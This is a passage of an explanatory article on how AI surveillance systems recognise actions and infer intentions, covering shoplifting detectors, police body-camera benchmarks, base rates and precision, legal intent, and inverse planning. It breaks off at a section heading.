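# How well AI systems interpret human actions and explain their decisions, and which security tasks can be left to them

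## Actions, intentions and AI decisions: the basic ideas

Shops, employers and police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to go through camera footage, records of computer activity and conversations that people have no time to watch or read. The software may only label what a person is visibly doing, such as running, falling or handcuffing someone, which researchers call action recognition. Often, though, its owners want to know the person's intention, which is what someone is trying to achieve by an action. Intentions are harder to identify because cameras don't record them. An alarm may lead a guard to stop a customer, or an employer to lock an account, so it matters how often alarms are right and whether anyone can explain why the software raised them.

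Take a shopper who lifts a bottle off a shelf and puts it into their own bag. The movement lasts perhaps two seconds. A shop could ask its software five different questions about it:

1. What object is present? (A bottle, and a bag.)
2. What movement occurred? (A hand carried the bottle from the shelf to the bag.)
3. What is the immediate goal? (To carry the bottle, or to hide it.)
4. What is the further intention? (To pay at the till, or to leave without paying.)
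5. Would the law call that an intention to steal?

### What it takes to answer each question

A single frame can be enough to identify an object such as a bottle, provided it is in view. Some shop systems discard this information. *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection* (Yao, Rashvand and colleagues, 2026) used footage from six cameras in an American store and, largely for privacy, reduced every customer to a moving skeleton of 17 points, which includes the wrists and hips but not objects such as the bottle.

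Recognising a movement takes several consecutive frames. The detectors that Yao and colleagues tested judge 24 frames at a time, which is 1.6 seconds at the store's recording speed, and most of the thefts in their collection lasted between 25 and 35 frames. Machine-vision researchers noticed long ago that recognising more than movement requires knowledge, which neither more footage nor a sharper camera supplies. In *Movement, Activity, and Action*, Bobick (1997) sorted the field by how much a machine has to know. It can recognise a movement with no knowledge of context or sequence, while an activity is a sequence of movements or states. In *Representation and Recognition of Human Behavior for Perception*, Bobick described actions as typically including interaction with the surroundings.

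To name the shopper's immediate goal, a system has to know what bags are for and how people usually handle goods in shops. Even then, it can describe the goal in more than one way. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a mouse running through a maze towards a piece of cheese. The mouse may want this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the same run fits all three. Similarly, the shopper's two seconds fit both "carry the bottle" and "carry the bottle where staff won't see it", which differ in what the shopper thinks about the staff. A system can use probability theory to weigh these goals, but the calculation needs assumptions about the shopper that the clip does not contain.

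Yao and colleagues say that, of five ways to hide an item, putting it in a bag while standing is the hardest to tell from normal shopping. This is plausible, but their figures support it only weakly. Detection scores for the five methods differ by at most about three points out of 100, and on some measures the detectors did worse when the bag was on the floor.

The further intention depends on things that happen elsewhere or later, or that never become visible. In a shop, for example, it can depend on whether customers may scan and pack goods as they go, or whether the shopper stops at the till five minutes later. Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) present *IntentVLM*, a system meant to help robots guess from video what people want. They note that an observer can only infer an intention, and that actions do not always reveal it. They assume that the person on camera is neither deceptive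 nor pursuing an unattainable goal. This is reasonable for a robot that watches someone make coffee, but a shoplifter is deceptive more or less by definition, so the assumption fails in exactly the cases that matter to a shop.

Datasets can hide this gap between movement and intention because annotators have already inferred the intention. In *Exploring Pose-Based Anomaly Detection for Retail Security* (Rashvand, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators marked frames as shoplifting when someone put items into a pocket or bag or hid them under clothing. Walking through the store with a bottle in hand counted as normal, so a shopper became a shoplifter the moment the bottle entered the bag. The rule may have done little harm in footage of real thefts, but software that reproduces such labels has only matched a movement that annotators called shoplifting. *Rethinking Open-World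 Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) includes a definition of shoplifting as "a customer secretly hiding store goods to avoid paying". A camera might show the hiding but not its purpose. An alternative wording in the same list, about a person who leaves the store with items and bypasses the checkout, is much closer to what a camera can see.

### Intent in law

Legal intent adds further conditions, which vary by jurisdiction. In England and Wales, the *Theft Act 1968* defines theft as dishonestly appropriating another's property with the intention of permanently depriving them of it. Taking property is not dishonest if the taker holds certain beliefs, such as that the owner would consent if they knew the circumstances, but it can be dishonest even if the taker is willing to pay. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Theft Act Offences*, describes a two-stage test in which the court first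 establishes what the defendant actually knew or believed, then decides whether the conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people.

The same guidance includes an example of two offences that could look identical on camera, however good the camera. A driver fills up with petrol and leaves without paying. If the driver had dishonestly decided before filling the tank not to pay, that is theft. If the driver decided afterwards, it is not theft, because the fuel no longer belonged to the garage, and prosecutors have to use a separate offence called making off without payment.

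Courts cannot see into minds either, yet they convict people of crimes that require intent. New York's definition of stealing, quoted in the New York Courts' *People v Webb*, requires an "intent to deprive another of property". In *People v. Olivo*, Cooke (1981), writing for the state's highest court, considered how a jury may find that intent in a self-service shop. One of the three defendants had done something very like the bottle example. He took a book from a shelf, looked up and down the aisle, put the book into his attaché case, set the case at his feet and went on browsing. The court upheld his conviction although he had not left the store. Cooke reasoned that shops invite customers to carry goods about, but that concealment, furtive looks and a walk towards the exit can all point to theft. He added that it would be a rare case in which the evidence proved the other elements of the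 crime but gave no ground to infer intent.

So behaviour can be good evidence of intention, sometimes very good. But the New York jury also heard the man deny hiding the book, and it could consider the whole episode, whereas a detector has only a second or two to work with. Other legislatures give the concealment itself more weight. Under the Virginia Code, wilfully concealing goods inside a shop is prima facie evidence of intent to defraud, meaning that it can establish intent if nothing counters it. In the trial of a customer accused of hiding some hats, a judge told jurors, according to the Virginia Courts, that concealment is evidence of such an intent "unless there is believable evidence to the contrary". Even this rule requires the concealment to be wilful, which again depends on the person's state of mind. The same bottle clip would carry different legal weight in Richmond and in London.

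### From the camera to the response

Several steps come between the shopper's action and any response to it. A sensor or a log supplies the raw record, such as a list of the files an employee copied. Software labels the action, infers a goal and produces a score. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. The system may give reasons for the alarm. A person then reviews the case, and someone responds by doing nothing, walking over to offer help or calling the police.

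Real products skip some of these steps. The detectors that Yao and colleagues tested do not identify actions or goals. They are trained on nearly 20 million frames of ordinary shopping and then score how far new movement departs from it. Yao and colleagues note that these scores are not probabilities. A high score means "unusual for this shop", and it is the shop that infers theft when it decides how to respond to an alarm.

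Other systems raise an alarm when they detect a specific gesture. Veesion, which sells detection software to retailers, explains in *What actions are detected by an intelligent shoplifting prevention solution* that its software sends an immediate alert when someone picks up at least four loose items and puts them in a bag. A customer who packs shopping into a rucksack while walking round the store and then pays for it would also fit that description. If a product is close to the body and concealment is uncertain, the software may pass the case to staff to check. Intel's *How it works* describes a store system in which each alert shows a severity, a person and a zone, and the kinds of suspicious activity include concealment, loitering and repeated visits. Labelling an action as concealment involves guessing the person's purpose, but repeated visits involve no such guess and are normal for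 regular customers.

A legislature can try to limit video analysis software to events that a camera can show. For the 2024 Olympics, France allowed real-time analysis to detect eight preset events, including an abandoned object, a person on the ground after a fall, a crowd movement and the start of a fire (Midy, 2026, *Rapport sur la proposition de loi*). On 16 February 2026, the National Assembly passed a similar bill for shops (Sénat, 2026, *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'utilisation par les commerçants d'outils d'analyse*). The software could again signal only preset events, but these would be events that may reveal a risk of theft. A later decree would have to list them, and because a camera cannot show intention, its drafters would have to decide which visible gestures to treat as signs of it.

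Newer systems also write out their reasons. *MA-CBP* (2025), which proposes a system for predicting criminal behaviour, shows the output of four programs for what appears to be the same clip of a man in a glasses shop. One program classified the video as normal, another mostly described the man's clothes, and a third reported that he stole a pair of glasses from the counter. MA-CBP itself produced a paragraph on his glances, his handling of the goods and the absence of "typical shopping or checkout behavior". MA-CBP's designers chose the example, so it doesn't show which program is best. The absence of checkout behaviour is also a questionable reason for suspicion, since the man is at a wall display, where customers don't pay.

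*MAVEN* (2026), a paper about software that annotates video, includes a report that addresses a question further up the list. The report describes a man who searches two desks and hides something under his shirt. Under the heading "Access legitimacy", it concludes that he did not appear to be doing authorised work, citing his manner and his lack of protective equipment. He may well have been a thief, but the software could not establish from his clothes and movements whether he was authorised, because that depends on an employer's records.

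Human review is supposed to catch such leaps. According to Midy, the member of parliament who reported on the French bill, the software alerts the shopkeeper to a suspicious movement, and the shopkeeper then studies the sequence and acts. Under the text the Assembly passed, an alert alone cannot be the basis for a decision about an individual or for a prosecution.

### When an alarm is right

An alarm system can produce four outcomes. A true positive is an alarm about a case the system is meant to detect, and a false positive is an alarm about a harmless one. A false negative, or miss, is a case the system should have flagged but didn't. A true negative is a harmless case that raises no alarm, which is by far the most common outcome in an ordinary shop.

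Three further terms describe how these outcomes add up. The base rate is how common the thing sought is among all the cases the system examines. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, which is what matters to a guard responding to one. People easily confuse the last two, but a low false-positive rate doesn't guarantee high precision. Where thefts are rare, most of a system's alarms can be false even if it flags only a small share of honest customers.

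A detector's precision depends on the mix of cases in the test. In the real-theft test set of Yao and colleagues, 1,933 frames show shoplifting and 2,432 show normal behaviour. That mix is sensible for comparing detectors, but shoplifting appears in a much smaller share of a real shop's footage, so precision there would be lower.

The four outcomes also depend on which of the five questions the alarm was meant to answer. Suppose the software flags the bottle as it goes into the bag, and the shopper then walks to the till and pays. The alarm was a true positive as a report of a movement but a false positive as a report of theft. A vendor who counts correctly detected movements and a shopkeeper who counts correctly detected thefts can look at the same week of alarms and honestly disagree about how well the product works.

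### Three meanings of transparency

People who ask for transparent AI can mean different things. An engineer may want to understand how a model calculates a score from a stretch of video. Research on this is called interpretability. It does not automatically establish what a system's goals are. Rajcic and Søgaard compare judging an AI system's goals from its behaviour with probing its internal states, and argue that neither method yields an objective measurement.

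A shopper stopped by a guard wants an explanation of that one decision, including which gesture set off the alarm, whether anyone looked at the clip before the guard came over, and what would have changed the outcome. A complete account of the network's arithmetic would be useless to the shopper, but a short, accurate answer might be enough to clear up a mistake on the spot.

Regulators and the public also want to know how a developer built and tested the system. A company can publish this information even if nobody understands the model's inner workings. The French shop bill relies heavily on this kind of openness. It requires a trial under conditions like those of real use, with a validation report, and full technical documentation from any outside supplier. An authority must publish a certificate of conformity before shops can use the system, and shops must tell customers that software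 is analysing the images. The operator must also keep a register of what staff did after each alert, which an inspector could use to work out how many alerts came to nothing.

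## Recognising what a person is doing on video

Software has to recognise that a shopper took a bottle before it can infer why. Developers mostly approach recognition in one of three ways: they estimate a person's skeleton and classify its movements, flag anything that differs from what a camera usually records, or give a sample of frames to a large model that answers in words. Each method discards most of the recording, and many of its mistakes result from what it discards.

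Some information is already missing from a video before any software analyses it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models, treats a video as a partial and lossy record of the world in front of the camera. For example, a camera over the shelves would not record a shopper asking at the door whether they could use their own bag.

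### Classifying movements from a skeleton

Fraunhofer IOSB's *Intelligent video surveillance enhances safety and privacy* describes how a police camera project in Mannheim, Germany, recognises behaviour. The software first finds the people in the picture. It then estimates the position of each person's body and limbs, which turns the person into a moving stick figure. A classifier uses these figures to label the behaviour, for example as hitting or kicking.

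In the 17-point skeleton format that Yao and colleagues used for their shop footage, 24 frames of one person come to 816 numbers, if each point has a horizontal and a vertical position. The same frames in high definition contain about 50 million pixels. Leaving out faces, clothes and lighting removes a lot of irrelevant variation, but the format also leaves out sound and objects. Without objects, an arm raising a hammer and an arm raising an umbrella can produce the same skeleton.

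The skeleton is also an estimate. If a shelf hides the shopper's hand, or fast movement blurs it, the software has to estimate the wrist's position or leave it out, and an error here carries over into the label. Fights are difficult because grappling people cover each other's limbs.

A classifier can only output the labels its developers trained it on. One trained only on hitting and kicking cannot label pickpocketing. Developers need example recordings to add a label, but according to Fraunhofer IOSB, hardly any exist from public spaces because of data protection. The Mannheim project therefore began with software developed under laboratory conditions.

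### Flagging departures from normal activity

Anomaly detection avoids the shortage of examples by learning from ordinary footage, which is plentiful. In *A Fine Grained Quality Assessment of Video Anomaly Detection*, Zhou, McGuinness and colleagues (2022) tested a typical design, the autoencoder. They cut video into clips of 16 frames, shrank each frame to 112 by 112 pixels and used an existing network to turn each clip into a list of 4,096 numbers. The autoencoder compresses that list to 32 numbers and then rebuilds it. Because it has learned only from normal clips, it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The anomaly score is the average squared difference between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones.

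Other designs also train without examples of anomalies. Some predict the next frame and measure how much the real frame differs from the prediction. One-class networks learn a boundary around normal examples and flag whatever falls outside it. Another group does train on anomalies, but to save labelling effort, people mark only whether each video contains one, and the network learns to identify the segments responsible.

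Each method produces a score with no label. Shrinking frames to 112 pixels across is likely to remove small details, and all three detectors that Zhou and colleagues tested did better on anomalies that were large in the picture. The basic assumption that an autoencoder will rebuild an abnormal event badly can also fail.

Even a perfect detector would find only what is unusual, and many of the anomalies in the standard test sets are not threats. In the UCSD Pedestrian set, filmed over a walkway, the anomalies are cyclists, skaters and the like. Those in ShanghaiTech include cars and bicycles among pedestrians, and those in Street Scene include jaywalking, loitering and cycling outside the bike lane. A high score on these sets shows that a detector can find a bicycle where bicycles are rare. Anomalies are not even rare in the UCSD footage, where Zhou and colleagues counted them in 68% of frames.

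Scores were much lower on UCF-Crime, a collection of real surveillance footage that includes burglary and shoplifting. Zhou and colleagues used average precision, which summarises what share of a detector's alarms are correct as its threshold varies. The one-class network did no better than random flagging, which would have scored about 0.06. The autoencoder reached 0.12, and the detector trained on both normal and anomalous videos reached 0.17. These results are four years old and come from simple networks, so they are weak evidence about the best detectors now. Still, it makes sense that the detector trained with some examples of crime scored highest.

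A practised thief may also move like any other customer, and if the "normal" training footage contains thefts that nobody noticed, the network learns them as normal. What counts as normal depends on the place, so running is unusual in a museum but not on a railway platform. Some methods rescale the scores within each video to run from 0 to 1, so the most unusual moment scores 1 even if nothing suspicious happens. Zhou and colleagues object to this because it assumes that every video contains an anomaly.

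*EgoSafetyBench* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish unsafe situations from routine activity that merely looks alarming. The benchmark is designed for robots, and its 1,200 scenes are filmed from a robot's viewpoint. Models acting as safety monitors missed some hazards, and misleading visual cues could cause them to misjudge a scene.

### Giving sampled frames to a video-language model

A video-language model takes video frames and text and answers in text. In the usual design, which Wu and colleagues outline, an encoder turns the frames into lists of numbers, a connector converts these into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. Users can ask about a behaviour in their own words, so nobody has to fix a list of behaviours in advance.

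*OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built with the police department of Rochester, New York, to search body-camera recordings. The system cuts each recording into overlapping 30-second windows and gives the model one frame per second along with the sound. For each window, the model fills in a form that includes a description, a transcript, the number of people, whether anyone has drawn a weapon, one of three levels of interest and an anomaly score. This score is a number the model writes when asked how unusual the window is, unlike anomaly scores that measure distance from learned normal footage.

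Sampling one frame per second misses much of a short action. Most of the thefts that Yao and colleagues collected lasted about two seconds, which leaves two frames, perhaps one of a hand at the shelf and one of a closed bag. *BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026) warns that models working from a few frames may invent events in longer videos, and that they struggle to tell similar actions apart, such as a handshake and a fist bump. The paper also cites an earlier test in which small models recognised a fight in the centre of the frame but did worse when events were noisy or partly hidden.

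Gupta and colleagues, some of whom work for the body-camera maker Axon, try to recover details missed in a model's first summary of a video. The model summarises a one-minute clip, another program generates questions from the summary, and the first model processes the video again to answer them. In their example, an officer chases a man, fires a Taser and pins him against a parked car. The first summary mentioned one officer. A question about whether others were present produced the answer that sounds and brief glimpses "imply multiple officers". A language model then wrote the final caption from the text alone, in which the same cues "confirm" that more officers were there. The questions uncovered a useful detail, but the final caption made it sound more certain without any further check of the video.

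Darkness and obstruction can also make video impossible to assess. Two trained annotators checked 500 of OmniEye's windows. One marked 34 as impossible to assess and the other marked 23, because the camera was blocked or pointed the wrong way, or the scene was too dark. Under OmniEye's instructions, the model must mark details it cannot determine, but the three levels of interest include no such option, so it still rates a black window.

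Context also gets lost between windows, because OmniEye summarises a whole recording from the written records of its windows. If the model leaves a detail out of its record of minute two, that detail is not available to explain minute ten. The model receives audio together with the pictures, so OmniEye can flag a window in which people look calm but someone is shouting.

Two annotators differed widely on how many of the same 500 windows were worth reviewing. One chose 278 and the other only 59. The first annotator had also chosen 56 of those 59, so the two mostly agreed on how to rank the windows but set different thresholds for review. OmniEye's anomaly score was helpful for ranking. The first annotator had marked 60% of its 25 highest-ranked windows as high priority, compared with 18% of all 500. Using OmniEye to filter out windows would have been dangerous, because a reviewer who skipped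 everything it labelled "Boring" would have missed 42 of the 90 windows that annotator marked as high priority.

### Twelve models on American police footage

Whether an officer drew a gun is a less subjective question. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around questions like this, using public body-camera videos. According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, it contains 185 hours of police footage from Washington, D.C., California, Illinois and Texas. A team of 33 students labelled clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute, noting whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical attention.

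Gonzalez Saez-Diez and colleagues tested 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 4.1, Llama-VID and Qwen 2.5VL. On one-minute clips, the most accurate were right about 77% of the time and the least accurate 11%. Princeton Engineering's headline figure of one failure in four therefore describes the best models. Overall accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, struggled with the label "Weapon Out".

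Olga Russakovsky, the computer scientist who led the work, blames the training material, which is staged, well lit and clear, while body-camera footage is grainy, blurred and fast-moving. That explanation is plausible. *Visual Timelines of Police Encounters in Body-Worn Camera Footage* (2026) notes that results also often weaken when researchers move a model to another department's footage, a new camera or a different mounting angle.

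Newer models have since replaced all five of those named, and nobody appears to have published EgoPolice scores for the replacements. The 77% is best read as showing what general-purpose models of 2025 could do. The researchers did not test the specialised products that police departments already buy, so the figure does not apply to them either. Chung, one of the two lead authors, argues that even 95% would be too low for deployment. Whether he is right depends on the job, because errors matter less in a tool that finds candidate clips for a person to watch than in one that writes the record.

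### Events, speakers and knives in the UK

*From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested how well AI pipelines could list what happened, when it happened and who said what in 27 published recordings from 16 UK police forces, 118 minutes in all. Mustafa and Husain compared three models released in 2026 with their own pipeline, which uses one program for the frames, another for the sound, and GPT-5 to sort the resulting text into 16 types of event, such as Taser use or handcuffing.

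They scored the event lists with a measure called F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of real events that the software reported:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reported event counted as correct if it had the right type and the time it shared with the true event was at least 30% of the total time the two covered. This is fairly lenient. If a struggle lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the software places it between seconds 15 and 25, the report counts as correct.

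| Pipeline | Event F1 | Events unsupported by the recording | Utterances with the wrong speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own | 63.1 | 13.6% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 14.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 29.5% | 47.6% |

The unsupported events are the most worrying, because they could enter a police file as fact. Not all of them are inventions, because the AI judge that checked each event against the recording also had to reject events that were only partly supported, uncertain or duplicated. A supported event may still be false, since the recording shows only the officer's side of the encounter. A supported event can also earn no credit towards F1, for example if its start and end times are too imprecise.

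Mustafa and Husain's pipeline got only 5.7% of the words wrong, but it missed more than a quarter of the utterances or assigned them to the wrong role (officer, member of the public or other). A perfectly transcribed threat does real harm if the record attributes it to the wrong person. Noise also made events harder to detect, and the best F1 fell to 49.7 in the three recordings dominated by shouting or crowds.

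In two of the recordings, the police themselves misread the context and restrained someone who turned out to be the victim. A clip that ended a minute earlier would have supported a confident and accurate description of officers restraining someone, but most viewers would have wrongly concluded that this person was the offender.

Mustafa and Husain compare these results with those of KnifeHunter, a system that compares a photograph of a knife with a catalogue of 543 kinds and ranks the likely matches. They scored it by mean average precision, which is higher when the correct matches appear nearer the top of the list. With about 125,000 irrelevant images mixed into the catalogue, it scored 85.7% on moderately difficult photographs and 63.4% on hard ones, which have unusual angles, clutter or heavy obstruction. Many of the hard photographs came from real investigations, so the lower figure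 probably better indicates how it would perform in casework. Police forces across the UK have used the system, but nobody has measured its accuracy in the field.

These percentages can't be compared with the F1 scores, which measure something else. The two tasks also differ in how people can check the answers. A knife corresponds to a specific catalogue item, so an analyst can compare it with the suggested match. Whether a scuffle amounts to an assault on an officer is partly a matter of interpretation, and checking it means watching the footage. Mustafa and Husain therefore propose that people verify every video output they use.

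The video test supports only rough conclusions. News outlets published 24 of the 27 recordings, so dramatic incidents are over-represented and routine encounters are scarce. Two AI models drafted the reference list of events and two people corrected it, but an event that both models missed could easily have stayed off the list. Mustafa and Husain did not measure how far the two people agreed before settling on a final version. They ran each pipeline once, gave no confidence intervals, and tested on the same recordings they had used to design their prompts. Their pipeline's 2.5-point lead over Gemini could well be due to chance. The finding that at least one event in eight was unsupported in every pipeline is more reliable, although it depends on the AI judge. The judge agreed with people on 96 of 100 events in a check, but only 25 of those 100 were unsupported, too few to show how often it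 accepts a false event.

### What viewers gather from three seconds

Bad footage is only part of the difficulty. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025), a Johns Hopkins University study, used 250 three-second clips of everyday social scenes. At least ten people had rated each clip on features such as how close together the people in it were and whether they were facing each other, communicating or acting together. The researchers tested how well a simple linear formula could predict these ratings from the internal activity of more than 350 models (348 for images, 8 for video and at least 20 for language).

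Models that process images did well on layout and badly on interaction. The predictions of one of the best, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, correlated with human ratings at 0.78 for whether people faced each other, but only at 0.32 for whether they were acting jointly. Video models were no better than image models on most ratings, even though they had information about movement. Language models did best on the social questions, and one of them reached 0.68 for acting jointly. But they received no video, only one-sentence descriptions written by people who had watched the clips. Those people had already done the hard part, recognising what was happening on video, and their instructions had asked them to describe "actions and interactions".

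The models were mostly older and smaller than today's, and none was a video-language model that answers questions in words, so the study does not show how current systems would perform. It also uses human agreement as its standard, which suits questions like whether two people are talking. Agreement is a weaker standard for judging intent, because viewers can all agree that a man looks friendly and still be wrong about what he wants.

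## Inferring a goal from an action, and why behaviour may not settle it

Once software has recognised an action, it can try to infer the goal behind it. People tend to choose actions that serve their goals, so an observer can consider which goal would make that action sensible. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning. The arithmetic is simple, but it requires numerical estimates of people's habits, options and competence.

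### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, express the idea with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P stands for probability, the vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees the person act. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would act this way. P(goal | actions) is the posterior, which the observer wants to know. To find it, the observer multiplies the likelihood by the prior for every possible goal, then divides each product by their sum. In the full formula, every term also depends on the environment, because the environment determines what else the person could have done.

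Suppose, for illustration, that one shopper in 500 means to steal, and that a thief would put a bottle into their own bag with probability 0.6, while a paying customer would do so with probability 0.02.

- Theft: 0.6 × 0.002 = 0.0012
- Payment: 0.02 × 0.998 = 0.01996
- P(theft | bagging) = 0.0012 ÷ (0.0012 + 0.01996) ≈ 0.057

A thief is 30 times as likely as a customer to bag the bottle, so seeing someone bag it raises the probability of theft almost thirtyfold, from 0.2% to about 6%. The probability is still low because customers far outnumber thieves, and most of the people who bag the bottle are customers. Among 10,000 shoppers, 12 of the 20 thieves would bag it, and so would about 200 of the 9,980 customers.

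If careful thieves behave exactly as customers do, their behaviour is equally likely from either group, so the probability of theft stays at 0.2% however long the software monitors them.

Even when the video is identical, the probability of theft also depends heavily on figures that a shop may not know. In a shop where one person in 50 steals, the probability would be 38%. In a shop that lets people scan and pack as they go, where perhaps 30% of customers would bag the bottle, it would be 0.4%.

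### Where the likelihoods come from

A shop cannot easily count how often thieves bag bottles, because it doesn't know about the thieves it missed. Baker and colleagues calculate likelihoods from an assumption instead, namely that people plan fairly rationally. In their model, an agent moves across a grid towards a goal and pays for every step until it arrives. A step along a row or column costs 1, as does standing still, and a diagonal step costs √2. The value of an action is minus the total cost that the agent can then expect to pay, and the agent chooses by this rule:

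P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

Here exp is the exponential function, and β measures how reliably the agent takes the better option. If one step leads to a route two units better than another, an agent with β = 2 is about 55 times as likely to take it. With β = 0.5, it is less than three times as likely. At β = 0 the agent moves at random, and an observer can't infer from its path where it wants to go.

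To test whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants an animation of a moving dot, described as an alien heading for one of three marked goals. A wall, sometimes with a gap, stood in its way. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went around a wall that had a gap, they gave a lower rating to a goal it could have reached sooner through the gap. When the wall was solid, the same detour didn't count against that goal.

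An option that somebody passes up can be evidence of their goal, but only to an observer who knows the option existed. For example, a shopper who uses their own bag has turned down a basket only if baskets were available.

The model also assumes that the agent knows its surroundings perfectly. If a tourist mistakenly thinks that every shop lets customers pack as they go, the model would wrongly treat the tourist's behaviour as a choice made knowing the rules. Baker and colleagues sketch an extension that infers beliefs as well as goals, but leave it for later work.

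Baker and colleagues open their paper with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. They built a model for each of these explanations, plus a rule of thumb that the alien is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards, and compared each one's predictions with people's ratings. In a second experiment, another 16 participants watched the whole path and judged what the alien had in mind at an earlier point.

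| Assumption about the agent | Correlation with ratings made during the movement | Correlation with ratings made afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal, pursued with some error | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| One final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Rule of thumb: the last thing it moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. The changing-goal model did best, though the rule of thumb came close, because all four made similar predictions on most trials. Their predictions differed mainly where the latest steps were ambiguous but the earlier path was clear. The experiment measured agreement with people rather than accuracy, since the dots had no actual goals. The possible goals were also limited to three letters on a screen, whereas nobody can list everything a shopper might want.

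For security, the change in the best-fitting β matters more than the correlations. For the changing-goal model, β fell from 2 in the first experiment to 0.5 in the second, which means participants treated the aliens as much less reliable planners. Baker and colleagues suggest that the second task may have been harder, or that their instructions may have lowered β by mentioning that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go. If the instructions were responsible, a single remark about the aliens' competence changed how much people inferred from their movements.

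### One behaviour, many sets of preferences

Machine-learning researchers study a more general form of the problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, in which they try to infer an agent's whole reward function. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action according to how much the agent values it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed agent behaves optimally and found that a large set of reward functions usually fits its behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every way of behaving equally good.

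Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every number in a reward function, for example, changes neither the order of the agent's preferences nor its behaviour. The ambiguity matters when it concerns situations the observer has not yet seen. Two shoppers might both like the bottle and find it easier to carry in a bag, but one hates taking things without paying and the other only hates getting caught. As long as a member of staff stands at the till, both bag the bottle, walk to the till and pay. An observer could watch a year of this footage without being able to tell the shoppers apart, but might do so within a minute if the till were unattended.

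Ng and Russell proposed a rule of thumb that picks the candidate reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This yields a single answer, which is useful for teaching a robot a skill from demonstrations. It is a much weaker basis for accusing somebody, because the person may not have the preferences that the rule selects.

Randomness in behaviour can help an observer infer a goal, because an agent that always takes its best option never shows whether the next best was almost as good or far worse. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch confirm in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function. They also show that if an agent mixes its choices in a known mathematical way, taking options less often the worse they are, the frequencies of its choices reveal how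 much the options differ in value. Behaviour in sufficiently different environments can then identify the reward function up to a constant. This requires the observer to know how the agent's choices vary, which nobody knows about a stranger in a shop.

### The observer must also assume how rational the person is

A shopper walks past the tills with an unpaid bottle. They may have never meant to pay and carried out their plan competently, or they may have meant to pay and forgotten. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so the observer's choice of explanation depends on how competent they assume the shopper to be.

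Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem applies to any behaviour and any goal. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. The person's policy π is what they would do in every possible situation. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. The proof already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly, so more footage of the person wouldn't help.

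Choosing the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour does not settle the goal either, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. Each explanation pairs a goal with a way of acting on it. Reversing both halves of a sensible pair describes a person who wants the opposite of what they seemed to want and always acts against their own wishes. The behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer. By this measure, the explanation that a customer wants to pay is about as simple as the explanation that the customer wants to avoid paying and gets it wrong every time.

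Other absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible, such as a person who wants nothing and merely happens to behave this way. A realistic pair has to include the details of human error. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the person would have to specify how large these effects are. They argue that realistic pairs are therefore more complex than the absurd ones, but this part of their argument is a conjecture, not a proof.

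People judge each other's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can do this only because they share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody could have derived them from observation alone. The assumptions are not universal, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

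Security guards don't need to worry about customers who want to steal but are perfectly inept at it. The theorem still matters because it shows that software can't learn what people intend from footage alone, however much it has, unless someone builds in assumptions about how people think.

A poor assumption about competence can also make an error grow as evidence accumulates. Inverse planning with β treats mistakes as random slips, but real mistakes often repeat. Someone with a failing memory may forget to scan the same item at the self-checkout every week. If software is built on the assumption that honest people forget on one visit in 100, independently each time, it calculates the chance of four lapses in a row as one in 100 million, and almost any other explanation comes out as more likely. Each further lapse raises its estimate of the probability of theft, even though someone who knew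 the customer would become more confident that the mistakes were honest.

### Assumptions and observations that narrow the answer

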